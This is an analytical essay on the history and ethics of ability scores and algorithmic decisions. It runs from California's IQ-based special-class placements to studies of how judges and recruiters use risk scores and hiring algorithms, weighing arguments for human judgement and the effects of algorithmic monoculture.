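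The choice of tests received far less thought than the scores did. In 1969 the state required approved IQ tests for EMR placement and left the list to Fred Hanson, a consultant in its education department who was not an expert on IQ tests. He wrote to about 100 school psychologists and county offices, received about 28 replies, spoke to test publishers, and chose mainly the tests that schools already used most. The State Board of Education wrongly assumed that experts had selected the tests and considered cultural bias, so it approved the list without noticing that the judgement had moved to one consultant.

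The cut-off was equally a choice. Before 1970, districts set it anywhere from about 75 to 85, and then the legislature lowered it to about 70. A child who scored 74 could therefore lose the label "retarded" with the same score. The lower cut-off helped to reduce enrolment from 57,148 in 1968–69 to 19,289 in 1976–77, but by the state's figures the Black share barely changed, from 25.5% to 25.4%.

The state argued that mild disability was more common among Black children. The court replied that Black children were not overrepresented to the same degree in classes for more severe disabilities. This weakens the state's argument but doesn't settle the matter, because severe disabilities more often have medical causes. A better point for the plaintiffs was that nobody had validated the tests for placing children more or less permanently in classes with little academic teaching. The court also found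 the tests culturally biased and banned their use for placing Black children in EMR classes. An appeal court later upheld part of the ruling and reversed part of it.

The finding of bias is less secure. Black psychologists retested several of the children, and according to Lee's case summary, *Larry P. v. Riles*, those who had scored below 75 now scored well above it. But the psychologists had both adapted the test to the children's backgrounds and worked to put them at ease, so the result does not show which change raised the scores. In 1980 a federal judge in Chicago reviewed every item in the Stanford-Binet and two versions of the Wechsler test for children. He found only nine items biased against Black children and let schools keep using the tests alongside other evidence.

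### AI as a yardstick of human skill

In *AI as a Measure of Human Intelligence*, the philosopher Matteo Pasquinelli extends the argument to present-day AI, which he claims has become a measure of human skill. He argues that once a system such as ChatGPT can do something, people no longer regard that ability as a mark of distinction, and schools and employers may begin to divide people into those a machine could replace and those it could not. His main example is a 2023 comparison of ChatGPT with 15-year-olds on PISA, the international school test run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. In his view, the decision to make this comparison already shows that people now use AI to judge human intellect.

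In that comparison, however, the exam was the standard, and ChatGPT was one of the things measured against it. For AI to be the standard, a school would have to mark pupils, or an employer set wages, by how far people outperform a machine. An employer who stops paying for translators because software translates well enough has done something like this, but Pasquinelli gives no figures on how common it is. AI would also be an unstable standard, because a comparison with a commercial system could change with every release, whereas the norms of an IQ test stay fixed for years.

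Pasquinelli also makes the historical claim that AI inherited statistical tools from psychometrics, the field that produced the IQ test. Frank Rosenblatt, who invented an early neural network called the Perceptron in the 1950s, was a psychologist by training. Pasquinelli argues that the Perceptron automated techniques for analysing many variables at once that Rosenblatt had learned from psychometrics. This is a much weaker claim, because it could be true even if nobody ever measured a person against AI. The same kind of statistics can also be used without ranking anyone, as when a farmer uses correlation to compare fertilisers. Software that scores interviews or CVs does help rank people, but it does so because of the task the employer gives it and the past decisions it learned from, regardless of where its mathematics came from.

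### Does a tool's origin settle its validity?

Defenders of testing make a similar point about the whole history, arguing that Terman's opinions about race do not determine whether a child's score predicts how quickly she will learn algebra. Some critics do write as if the history were enough to discredit testing. The education writer Audrey Watters, in *Intelligence Testing Regimes and Theatrics*, tells anyone who invokes intelligence that "this is the legacy you are a part of". Cave is more careful and grants that the misuse of the concept does not discredit psychometrics as a whole.

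A concept's being thick also doesn't make measurements of it false. Health is a thick concept, yet blood pressure predicts strokes. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li accept a limited form of neutrality. Values properly influence which tasks go into a test and which outcomes it should predict, but once those are settled, researchers should use only evidence to judge whether the predictions come true.

The objection refutes the argument from origins but not the critics' point about evidence. Test makers have traditionally validated IQ tests against school grades and occupational status. Akbay considers this circular, since the tests resemble school exams and status depends a good deal on schooling. He goes too far if he means that such correlations are worthless, because a school that wants to know who will struggle with schoolwork has good reason to use a test that resembles that work. But the correlations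 are poor evidence that the test measures an ability that exists apart from school.

Path dependence is a more serious difficulty, because it can make a test look more accurate than it is. Suppose many pupils score 69 and go into a class like California's, while many others score 71 and stay in ordinary lessons. If scores have a correlation of 0.5 with later reading, the two points between them predict a difference of only

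0.5 × (2 / 15) ≈ 0.07 standard deviations.

If the first group reads a full standard deviation worse four years later, the placement must account for nearly all of the gap. An analyst who correlated scores with reading across the district would treat that gap as evidence for the test. To rule out an effect of placement, the test's defenders need studies in which nobody acted on the scores, or comparisons of pupils just above and just below a cut-off.

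### People ranked each other before there were tests

The other common reply is that human judgement ranked people too. Cave's own history supports this, since Aristotle and the colonial powers ranked people without IQ tests. Binet began his work partly because one physician might label a person an "imbecile" and another label the same person a "moron". *Buck v. Bell* shows that officials could have a person sterilised without citing a score.

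California also provided a rough experiment. In January 1975 it suspended IQ testing for all EMR placements, and schools had to rely on other evidence. In the 20 districts with most of the state's Black pupils, the court could compare new placements before and after:

| District | Black share of all pupils, 1976–77 | Black share of new EMR placements, 1973–74 | Black share of new EMR placements, 1976–77 |
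|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 districts | about 27.5% | 50% | 46% |
| Los Angeles | 24.1% | 50.7% | 50.1% |
| Vallejo | 28.1% | 57.1% | 25.0% |
| Bakersfield | 15.8% | 41.4% | 15.6% |
| San Diego | 15.5% | 20.9% | 33.6% |
| Stockton | 16.4% | 18.0% | 35.5% |

The overall fall was unlikely to be due to chance, and the court took it as consistent with the view that the tests had contributed to the imbalance. But most of the imbalance remained without the tests, and in San Diego and Stockton it grew. Some of the numbers are small (Stockton made 61 new placements in 1973–74), and the staff who now judged without scores had learned their idea of a "retarded" child while using them. Even so, the figures make it hard to blame the tests for most of the imbalance. They do not show that unaided judgement was worse, because the overall share fell slightly and nobody checked whether either method had picked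 the right children.

A score can also give an old prejudice more authority than a teacher's opinion would. Parents can ask a teacher why she thinks their son is slow and point out what she has missed, but they will find it harder to argue with a score of 68, especially if the school believes the number measures something fixed. But a score also leaves a record. The plaintiffs in California could show what the cut-off was, how it had changed and who had chosen the tests, which would have been much harder if each school had relied on impressions.

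### What survives

A score can contain real information about how someone will do at a task, even when prejudiced people designed the test, so the critics cannot sustain the claim that ability scores are nothing but social rank. But they are still right that for every test someone has to choose which abilities matter, which group differences count as faults and where to put the cut-off, and that accuracy alone cannot justify those choices.

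Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li want test makers to state their value judgements openly, and they cite the AI benchmark HELM as a model. SuperGLUE, an older benchmark for language systems, averaged the results of eight tasks into one score for "general-purpose" language understanding. HELM reported several measures for each of many practical uses, and its makers explained why they had chosen those measures and listed what was missing. However, HELM does not give a simple ranking, which a school with one place to fill may need.

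They also argue that decisions should require stronger evidence when a mistake would do more harm. A test with a given validity coefficient may therefore be good enough for deciding whether to offer a child an extra reading lesson, but not for deciding whether to take her out of ordinary schooling for years.

The Larry P. injunction was still in force when *Special Education Assessment of African American Students* (Calomese, 2022) set out the rules for California's schools. By then the EMR category was gone, and the law no longer let schools rely on any single measure to decide that a child had a disability. Some Black parents had objected to the ban on IQ tests and wanted the tests to help determine whether their children belonged in special education at all. In 1992 a federal judge agreed that the ban denied them the full range of assessments for their children solely because of their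 race, and Walsh (1994) reported that an appeals court had upheld the decision.

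## The case for human judgement even when the score is accurate

Defenders and critics of ability scores argue mostly about what the scores measure and how well. Some philosophers and lawyers set that dispute aside. They think Dana may have a claim to a human decision even if the freight company's formula picks better dispatchers than its managers do and the company can justify every choice behind it. They offer four arguments, each with one premise about what institutions owe people and another about what a score doesn't provide.

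| Argument | What institutions owe people | Why a score may fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Individual judgement | A decision on the merits of their own case | It treats them as a typical member of a statistical class |
| Contestability | Reasons they can check and challenge | It may come without reasons, or without anyone who can change the result |
| Public legitimacy | Public decisions that citizens can follow and take part in | Few citizens understand the calculation or know who chose its aims |
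| The question itself | A decision about everything that matters in the case | It favours whatever is easy to measure, so the institution ends up answering a different question |

None of these premises requires the score to be wrong, so the evidence that formulas predict better than experts does not answer them.

### Judging a person as one of a class

In *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, Binns (2022) uses "individual justice" to mean that an official should assess each case on its own merits, without comparing it to earlier cases or generalising from them. He argues that only human judgement can provide this. He also distinguishes individual justice from consistency and non-discrimination, so a formula could do well on both and still fail to provide it.

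In *State v. Loomis* (2016), a Wisconsin defendant made a similar complaint about COMPAS, a program the trial court had used to estimate his risk of reoffending. He objected that the estimate came from statistics about other people. Solove and Matsumi, in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, report that the state's supreme court rejected the complaint and held that the program simply gave the judge "more complete information". Geddes (2022), in *The Death of the Legal Subject*, argues that courts can't reconcile such predictions with the law's commitment to individualised justice. The predictions draw their authority from whole populations, whereas the law has traditionally gained credibility by looking closely at the individual.

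The objection to judging people as members of a class applies less obviously to an ability score than to COMPAS, because Dana's 107 comes from her own answers. But the company then judges her as a member of a class when it expects her to perform as well as people who scored 107 have performed on average.

The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer replied to complaints of this kind in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003) by pointing out that people generalise too. A manager who wants to interview Dana because of her six years on a night desk is relying on a belief about experienced dispatchers that he formed by watching other people. A judge who thinks a defendant looks remorseful has learned from other defendants what remorse looks like. If individual justice rules out all generalisation, human predictions can't provide it either.

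Schauer's reply is less convincing when the decision is not a prediction. A risk formula will usually count youth against a defendant, because young people reoffend more often, but many judges think a nineteen-year-old is less to blame than a man of forty who did the same thing. Narayanan (2025) reports in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* that judges who override risk scores often do so for moral reasons like this one. The judge is still applying a general belief about young people, but it concerns what they deserve, so a more accurate forecast would not replace it.

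People can also notice things that nobody thought to put in the rules. Narayanan describes a Facebook moderator who saw a family photograph in which everyone was white except one Black child. The caption said that no home is complete without a pet. The company banned dehumanising speech, but she could not persuade her manager to remove the post, apparently because no rule covered an insult that depended on the picture and the caption together. An official with some discretion can use a case like this to work out what a rule is for, whereas a trained model applies the boundary it has already learned, sometimes with great confidence, until someone corrects it. But the people at Facebook also failed to act on the insult, because the company expected them to follow the rules, so human decision-makers provide individual justice only if their institution lets them depart from the rules.

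Binns adds that institutions may apply human judgement unevenly. If the freight company reconsiders only applicants who phone to complain, confident people will get a second look while the cut-off alone decides for everyone else. Similar unevenness already exists between occupations. According to Narayanan, employers use automated video interviews and personality games mostly for retail and call-centre jobs, and rarely to hire the software engineers and psychologists who build such tools. He thinks it demeans applicants to make them perform for a machine and guess what will score well, even if the results show no bias by race or sex.

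### Reasons that a person can contest

Someone who has lost a job or a benefit may care more about being able to show that the decision was wrong than about who made it. In the 2010s the Dutch authorities used an automated system to accuse people of welfare fraud, and the resulting scandal led the prime minister and his cabinet to resign in 2021. Narayanan cites the case as part of a wider pattern of governments making such accusations from flawed data and giving people no chance to appeal. He considers the lack of appeals itself a cause of harm, which a test for bias would not detect. Appeals require staff, and saving on staff is a main reason to automate. Narayanan and a colleague found that vendors repeatedly sold tools as fully automatic and then, when errors appeared, pointed to fine print that left the final decision to a human.

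A defender of scores can answer that a published formula is easier to contest than an impression. If the company tells Dana that she scored 107 and needed 110, she can ask for a re-mark, or point to the server log that shows the test freezing. If a manager tells her that she was "not quite the right fit", she has nothing to check. A written record of this kind helped the families in *Larry P.*

This answer works for a simple formula that the institution has published, but many inferred scores are neither simple nor public. Narayanan notes that reporters at Bavarian Broadcasting tested Retorio, a program that assesses applicants from video, and found that the same recording scored much higher after they digitally added a bookshelf or a pair of glasses. An applicant who lost marks for sitting in front of a bare wall would struggle to guess the reason.

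Even when a formula is published, some objections can't be heard. Dana can prove that somebody marked her test wrongly, but she can't argue that six years on a night desk should make up for three points unless somebody has the authority to set the cut-off aside. At present, only a person can fill that role. Narayanan imagines software that could explain its decisions, accept proof that its data are wrong and pass unusual cases to a human, but in 2025 he did not think it was close. If it existed, many people could get a fair hearing without a human judge. The argument therefore supports a right to appeal more strongly than a right to a human decision. Huq (2020) observes in *A Right to a Human Decision* that European data-protection law has already embraced the right to a human decision.

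### Public decisions and "algocracy"

In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), the philosopher John Danaher argued that government by algorithm, or "algocracy", can undermine the legitimacy of public decisions even where it improves their results. Citizens need to be able to understand how the state reaches its decisions and to take part in them, and complex software makes both harder. Rule by experts has long faced a similar objection, since people who receive excellent laws from a wise council still have no say in them. The argument applies to courts, state schools and benefit offices, but much less to a freight company, which has no duty to give applicants a say in its decisions.

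A health service allocating organs for transplant might try to save as many years of life as possible, or it might give some weight to whether patients brought their illness on themselves. Narayanan writes that as algorithms took over this allocation, the first kind of aim gained ground over the second, and that this large change in medical ethics seems to have happened with little public awareness or debate.

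But a government can lose public control of a decision without any software, as California did when it left the choice of IQ tests to one consultant. Ordinary administrators often leave their aims unclear too. Narayanan draws on the political scientist Charles Lindblom, who argued in 1959 that officials discover how much they value, say, speed over accuracy by choosing between particular policies, rather than settling on their values beforehand. A machine-learning system, however, needs a stated goal before it can start. If the officials have not agreed on one, the programmers may pick whatever is technically convenient.

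When officials have to state a goal, the public can also have a say in it. California's legislature could debate and lower the IQ cut-off for special classes, but could not have voted on the private impressions of hundreds of school psychologists. Narayanan also cites a study of the detention of people awaiting trial, in which the legal scholars Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked members of the public to choose between being the victim of a given crime and spending a given time in jail. The answers implied that even a short stay in jail is so harmful that only an extremely high risk of serious crime could justify it. Stevenson and Mayson concluded that no existing risk tool can identify people who meet that standard. The public's values thus gave a reason to set a risk threshold very high, or not to use one.

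Danaher's argument is therefore strongest against systems that are secret, or so complex that citizens would learn very little from a published version. It also applies to a judge's unexplained hunch, but it is weak against a short formula that a legislature has debated.

### When a number changes the question

Solove and Matsumi accept that human decisions are often bad, but they think an algorithm makes a different decision, rather than the same one with fewer mistakes, because it gives more weight to what people can easily count. A court can check whether a defendant committed a crime, but there is no correct answer to how long his sentence should be. That depends on what punishment is for. Even if a program predicts reoffending very well, the judge still has to decide how much reoffending should matter, and a judge who sees a precise risk score may give risk more weight than she otherwise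 would. The risk can also change, since it depends partly on the sentence, on whether the defendant gets any training in prison, and on how people treat him when he comes out.

Their other main example is a law school that uses an algorithm to find applicants who will pass the bar exam and get well-paid jobs. The algorithm could do this accurately and still overlook someone who would fail the exam once and pass later, or someone who wants a law degree in order to work in journalism or for a charity. By using it, the school would have decided what its degree is for, perhaps without noticing. IQ scores had a similar effect in California's special-class placements, where they crowded out evidence about children's everyday lives.

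Schauer's point applies here too, because managers also simplify. Solove and Matsumi concede that people crave rankings and take shortcuts when a judgement is hard. An interviewer who favours a firm handshake has also replaced the question of who would do the job well with a different one. Machines can also consider some things that are hard to count. A current language model can read both Dana's reference and her test result. But if the company asks the model for a mark out of ten, that mark still depends on a decision about how much six years of night work should count against three points on a reasoning test, and the same decision will then apply to everyone. Solove and Matsumi think admissions officers should be free to be somewhat inconsistent, so that they can make exceptions and balance a class, but officers who use that freedom will give up some of the consistency that makes formulas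 accurate.

Wang, Kapoor and colleagues make a more specific case against "predictive optimisation", their term for algorithms that use machine learning to predict what individuals will do, so that an institution can make decisions about them. On the project's website, *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023), they conclude that any such use should be presumed illegitimate unless the developer explains how it avoids a set of recurring flaws. In the abstract of the published version, Wang and colleagues (2024) make a different claim, that these systems "fail on [their] own terms" because they do not deliver the accuracy, fairness and efficiency that their sellers promise. They tested this claim by reviewing 387 reports, articles and other documents. A developer who could prove that a score was accurate would have answered a good part of this second charge.

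Even when a prediction is accurate, Narayanan argues, institutions often need to know what difference an intervention will make, not only what will happen without one. In his example, a college can predict perfectly which students will drop out, and offers them all extra tutoring. One is failing his courses. Another is doing well but plans to leave and start a company with investors' money. The prediction is right about both, but tutoring will help only the first.

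It also helps explain why he thinks fairness is a property of institutions and not of algorithms. In 2016 ProPublica reported that among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had wrongly labelled Black defendants as high risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Narayanan asks readers to imagine that the investigation had found no such gap. People could still ask whether a court should jail someone for a crime he has not yet committed, and whether he can challenge the estimate. Narayanan thinks a statistical test of the algorithm cannot answer such questions, and that asking "Is this algorithm fair?" about the algorithm alone is a category error. By his reasoning, a company with a moderately accurate test and a good appeals process could treat Dana more fairly than one with an excellent test and no appeals process.

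### One score and ten employers

The philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman worry about many institutions using the same algorithm, which researchers call algorithmic monoculture. A good applicant who is rejected because one employer has an odd way of choosing staff can try the next, but if every employer uses the same method, she may be rejected everywhere. She would have grounds to complain whatever her race or sex, since a shared algorithm could shut out people who have nothing else in common.

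Suppose that Dana is qualified and applies to ten employers, each of which wrongly rejects 20% of qualified applicants. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten reject her is

0.2¹⁰ ≈ 0.0000001,

or about one in ten million. If all ten use the same score and the same cut-off, one rejection means ten, and the chance is one in five. Each employer is exactly as accurate as before, and the average qualified applicant gets two wrongful rejections either way. Under the shared score, however, one person in five gets all ten of them and the other four get none.

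Human errors are never fully independent, so the first figure is too optimistic. Suppose that one qualified applicant in ten has something in her file that all managers dislike, such as a long employment gap, and that each manager rejects 80% of these applicants. To keep the overall error rate at 20%, each manager must reject about 13% of the other qualified applicants. The chance that all ten managers reject a qualified applicant is then about 1.1%, almost all of it from the group with the disliked feature (0.1 × 0.8¹⁰).

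| How the ten employers decide | Qualified applicants whom all ten reject |
|---|---|
| Separately, with independent errors | about 1 in 10 million |
| Five share one score, five decide independently | about 1 in 16,000 |
| Separately, but with a common prejudice | about 1 in 93 |
| All share one score and one cut-off | 1 in 5 |

A common prejudice among managers therefore does great harm, though still much less than a fully shared score.

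Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, think that figures like these mislead. The example assumes that every employer hires everyone who passes its test, so there are more jobs when employers disagree. In reality the number of jobs is roughly fixed, and an employer that loses its first choice goes to the next candidate on its list. If three candidates apply to two employers that hire one person each, and every ranking is equally likely, each candidate has a one in three chance of being left out. This is true whether the employers share a ranking (two of the six possible rankings leave the candidate out) or rank separately (12 of the 36 possible pairs do).

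The same point applies to Dana's case. Suppose 1,000 qualified people want 500 jobs. Under the shared score, 200 of them fail everywhere, and the other 800 each have a 62.5% chance of a job. With independent errors, almost everyone passes somewhere, and each person has about a 50% chance of a job. Either way, 500 people miss out. Before the test, each person's chance under the shared score is also 50%, because they have an 80% chance of passing and then a 62.5% chance of a job.

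The arrangements differ once people have their results, and the difference grows when those people apply again. Independent employers might well misjudge different people next year, whereas with a shared score that never changes, the same 200 would fail again. Hedden and Raghavan reply that any decent algorithm will take account of recent work and new qualifications, so its rankings will change. That may be true of many inferred scores, but a reasoning test does not take account of Dana's latest year at work, and a highly reliable test is designed to give her much the same result each time. Their defence of monoculture is therefore weaker for ability scores than for hiring algorithms in general.

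Hedden and Raghavan also disagree with Creel about the value of human attention. Creel holds that an applicant has had a chance at a job only if a person considers her application. Hedden and Raghavan answer that having someone read her file does her little good if she never learns of it and still doesn't get the job. If they are right, a company can't meet the demand for human judgement just by having somebody glance at every CV.

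A shared score may also harm employers. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two firms that each hire one person, using either their own method or a more accurate algorithm available to both. Under some conditions, each firm does better by choosing the algorithm, whatever the other does, but the two people hired would be better on average if both firms used their own methods. If the algorithm underrates a strong candidate, both firms will overlook her. A second firm that uses its own method brings new information and may find her.

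This result does not hold under all conditions. Raghavan, who worked on both papers, concludes with Hedden that separate algorithms do better than one shared algorithm of equal accuracy, but that combining the separate algorithms could work at least as well, if firms could do it in practice. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) examines another model of hiring and finds no grave risk to overall welfare. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) finds that the outcome depends largely on how firms use the score. If they all interview the highest scorers, every applicant gets the same answer from every firm, and the firms waste interviews competing for the same people. They can do much better if each considers whom the others are likely to approach. These findings all come from models, which do not measure how often real employers share a score.

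The remedies need not involve human judgement. Creel would prefer firms to add some randomness to their screening. Ten different formulas would also protect Dana from failing everywhere, and might do it better than ten managers who all distrust a gap in a CV. A shared score can even make unfair treatment easier to detect, as Hedden and Raghavan point out, because there is only one ranking to examine. They mention Kyle Behm, whose story the mathematician Cathy O'Neil tells in *Weapons of Math Destruction* (2016). One firm after another rejected him, and he eventually learned that they were all using the same hiring algorithm, which had apparently marked him down because of a mental health condition. If ten managers had rejected him out of the same prejudice, he might never have found out why.

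## The case that people still decide, and what they do with a score

Much of this dispute can seem beside the point to people who work with scores every day, because in most institutions a person sees the number, can ignore it and makes the decision. Criminal courts almost always let judges depart from a risk tool's recommendation (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019, *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*). In hiring, *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 survey in which only 21% of companies rejected applicants without human review. Workday, which sells hiring software, says that its customers make the decisions. Those who hold this view add that officials are stubborn and often disregard scores. If they are right, scores displace less judgement than critics fear, but also improve fewer decisions than defenders of formulas hope.

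But at the freight company, "people still decide" could mean that the hiring manager often overrules the software's flag, that he chooses better people when he does, or only that somebody opens Dana's file. One can be true without the others. The manager could overrule the software every day and hire worse people as a result. He could also have excellent judgement about the 80 files it shows him but never see the other 320.

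The best evidence comes from American courts, where scores estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend or miss a hearing. This evidence applies to ability scores only by analogy, and judges face elections and legal duties that a hiring manager does not. The findings about how officials respond to a form with a number and a recommendation still carry over, as do the methods for telling whether the form made any difference.

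### What judges did with a risk score

Virginia abolished parole in 1994. To free prison beds for violent offenders, it also set out to divert a quarter of nonviolent offenders from jail and prison. From July 2002, courts across the state used a risk score for many people convicted of drug, larceny or fraud offences. A probation officer or prosecutor adds up points for facts such as age, employment and earlier convictions. If the total falls below a cut-off, the judge's cover sheet has a ticked box recommending an alternative punishment.

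Stevenson and Doleac compared defendants just on either side of the cut-off, who were much alike except that only those below it were recommended for diversion. Those just below it were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. The recommendation clearly influenced judges, yet fewer than half of the people it covered were diverted. Compared with similar offenders before 2002, low scorers got shorter sentences and high scorers longer ones, while total imprisonment for nonviolent offenders stayed about the same. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust fall in reoffending, although locking up riskier people should have reduced crime. Over time, judges seemed to use the score less.

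Age explains part of this, because youth raised a defendant's score but judges tended to treat it as a reason for leniency. After the tool arrived, young defendants' chance of imprisonment rose by 4 percentage points relative to older ones. If judges had followed every recommendation, it would have risen by 15. Stevenson and Doleac (2024) calculate that full compliance would have reduced imprisonment overall but lengthened sentences for the young. The judges were pursuing an aim that the score left out, so their overrides were not simply bad forecasts. But among defendants with the same high scores, they were more likely to be lenient with white defendants than with Black defendants.

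Virginia introduced the score and the recommendation together, so it is hard to tell which of them changed the judges' decisions. Kentucky introduced them separately. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied about 131,000 bail decisions there between March 2011 and June 2013. Court staff used a checklist to rate each arrested person as low, moderate or high risk, and judges could hear the rating over the phone. In June 2011 a new law kept the checklist but recommended release without money bail for everyone rated low or moderate risk. Judges could override the recommendation with a reason as short as "flight risk".

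Release without money bail became about 50% more common, relative to high-risk cases, for the people the recommendation covered. The law also required judges to consider the ratings, which some had probably ignored before. After accounting for that, Albright estimates that the recommendation itself made release without money bail 30–40% more common in cases near the cut-off.

Most judges had already known the ratings, so the recommendation told them nothing new about the defendants. Albright's explanation is that it gave them cover. In Albright's model, a judge demands money bail when

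chance of misconduct × cost of being blamed > chance of detention × cost of detention.

Suppose a defendant has a 20% chance of misconduct, and the judge weighs the blame she would face for it at 10 units. Money bail has a 50% chance of keeping him in jail, which she weighs at 3. She demands money bail because 0.2 × 10 = 2 is more than 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. If she can now point to the legislature's recommendation and weighs the blame at only 6, the expected blame falls to 1.2 and she releases him without money bail, although she thinks he is just as risky as before.

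Judges may also have felt bound to do what the legislature asked, which would produce the same figures. Evidence from elections gives some support to the blame explanation. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote. Their behaviour returned to normal soon afterwards, with little change in misconduct. The freight company's manager answers to a boss rather than voters, and he can more easily explain a bad hire who scored 118 than one who scored 107.

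Kentucky also shows why an override rate is a poor measure of independence. Before the law, judges released 32% of defendants without money bail, while the new recommendation was to do so for 90%. That share then rose by about half, so the tool changed judges' decisions a great deal even though they still went against roughly half of its recommendations. Conversely, a manager who never departs from the score may have reached the same view without it.

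The effect on release was much smaller. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) report that the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants in Kentucky rose from 63% to 67%. Full compliance would have raised it by 37 percentage points. One likely reason is that many defendants who no longer had to post money would have paid it. Albright also found that judges departed from the lenient recommendation more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same risk.

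### Whether overrides make decisions better

The older comparisons of experts and formulas left open whether people are good at correcting a formula's answer. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) tested this on 37,855 bail cases and 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The judges saw two risk scores, each from 1 to 6, and a recommendation to release or detain. They overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain, or 18% overall.

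To judge the overrides, the researchers had to know what detained defendants would have done if released, which nobody can observe. The city assigns judges to shifts more or less at random, so all judges see similar defendants. Some judges release almost everyone with a low enough score. From the pattern across judges, the researchers could estimate how often a whole group of defendants would have missed court or been arrested again if everyone in it had been released. They then compared each judge with a rule that releases the same share of defendants, starting with the lowest scores. For example, a judge who releases 83 in every 100 is compared with a rule that releases the 83 lowest scorers. This keeps a lenient judge from looking unskilled merely because she releases more people.

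On average, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher under the judges than under the rule, an increase of about 15%. Nine judges in ten did worse than the rule, and nearly 70% of all judges would have done at least as well by choosing their overrides at random. The remaining tenth beat the rule, though they overrode it about as often as their colleagues and for defendants who looked similar on paper.

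The better judges seem to have used facts outside the score well. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, drug problems and money, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also put too much weight on out-of-state addresses and detained more low-risk people after hearing about a serious violent arrest in an unrelated case. The better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement, but otherwise the two groups had similar backgrounds and experience.

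Angelova and colleagues warn that their estimates are too imprecise to identify individual good judges reliably, so courts could not use them to let only those judges override the algorithm. The comparison is unusually fair because the city's law lets bail judges consider only the risk of misconduct. In Virginia's sentencing courts, the same method would count mercy towards a nineteen-year-old as a mistake. The bail judges generally decided from a written report before a hearing of less than five minutes, at which they seldom asked anything. The results therefore provide little evidence about what a long conversation might reveal.

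Hiring managers may have the same trouble. Angelova and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Hoffman, Kahn and Li, in which managers who often overrode hiring recommendations hired worse employees. As a possible counterexample, they mention that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other patients do, perhaps because they know more.

### Following the machine and giving up on it

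Automation bias can lead people to miss a problem because the machine did not flag it, as well as to follow a wrong recommendation.

Wilson and colleagues asked 528 people to choose candidates for 16 jobs, from nurse practitioner to housekeeper. In each of 1,526 rounds, a participant had four minutes to read a job description and five CVs and pick three people to interview. The CVs described similarly qualified men, with names and club memberships that suggested their race. In some rounds, participants also saw recommendations from a simulated AI that was neutral, moderately biased or completely biased. Without advice, or with neutral advice, participants chose white and non-white candidates equally often. When the advice favoured one group, participants favoured that group too, up to 90% of the time, whether or not the bias matched common stereotypes. Experience of hiring made no difference.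 Participants' opinion of the advice mattered, but some who thought it poor still followed it.

Because the candidates were about equally good, participants lost little by following the advice. The experiment does not show that they would have passed over a clearly better person, as the manager does when he ignores Dana's six years on the night desk. But participants who kept seeing recommendations for men of one race had reason to be suspicious, and most did not act on it. When participants first took a test of their unconscious associations between race and status, their chance of choosing candidates who went against the stereotype rose by up to 13%.

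Dell'Acqua argues in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* that as AI improves, the people overseeing it have more reason to let it decide. Suppose a manager takes five minutes to check a file and always catches an error. If the software is wrong about 25 files in 100, checking them all takes him 20 minutes per error. If it is wrong about only five, it takes him 100 minutes per error, and he may well stop checking. According to the summary of Dell'Acqua's results in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026), experienced recruiters benefited from lower-quality AI, but with higher-quality AI they did worse than inexperienced ones.

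People can also rely too little on an algorithm, a tendency Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey named in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015). In several of their experiments, participants forecast how well business students would do and could stake their pay on either their own forecasts or a statistical model's. Those who had seen the model make mistakes were less willing to rely on it, even when they had also seen it do better than a person. They forgave their own mistakes more easily. In later experiments, the same researchers found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly.

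Whether people defer to a score or reject it may therefore depend on which of its errors they see. A hiring manager sees the poor workers who were hired on high scores but never meets the good ones who were rejected for low scores. He could easily learn to distrust high scores while still trusting low ones, which would not help Dana.

### Files that nobody opens

A judge sees a defendant whatever the risk score, but many job applications are never reviewed by a person. Suppose the freight company's software sorts its 400 applicants by test score, and the manager works down the list until he has read 80 files. He disagrees with the software about 16 of them, so his override rate is 20% of the files he read but 4% of all applicants. Dana's score of 107 ranks her about 130th, so he never reads her file. The company can truthfully say that its software rejected nobody, and a survey that covers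 only automatic rejection would miss her case.

Kaya and Bogers studied recruiters in a similar position at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. From April 2023 to July 2025, these recruiters searched a database of more than 180,000 CVs for candidates for 58,765 jobs. For each job, they first saw a list from a program that compares the text of the advertisement with that of each CV and predicts how well they match. This prediction is an inferred score, not an ability score. The recruiters could use the list or search for themselves instead. On average they viewed 106 CVs per job, about one in every 1,700 in the database, and contacted 23 people.

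That fraction overstates the problem, because most of the other CVs must have belonged to people with no interest in the job. Skipping the list does not solve the problem either, since recruiters who did so used an ordinary search engine with keywords and filters, which also hid most files.

Kaya and Bogers compared how often women and men with suitable qualifications reached each stage. The recruiters' own choices were fairer than the program's list, and the results were fairest when recruiters went through the list first and then searched for more people. These findings are more encouraging than those of the experiment by Wilson and colleagues, but Jobindex hides candidates' names, photographs and gender, and its recruiters can look beyond the program's suggestions. The study also has weaknesses as a test of human oversight. Recruiters chose when to use the list, often according to how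 hard a job seemed, so the jobs where they used it may differ from the rest. Jobindex does not know who got hired, so the results cover fairness between women and men but not the quality of the choices. Kaya also works for Jobindex.

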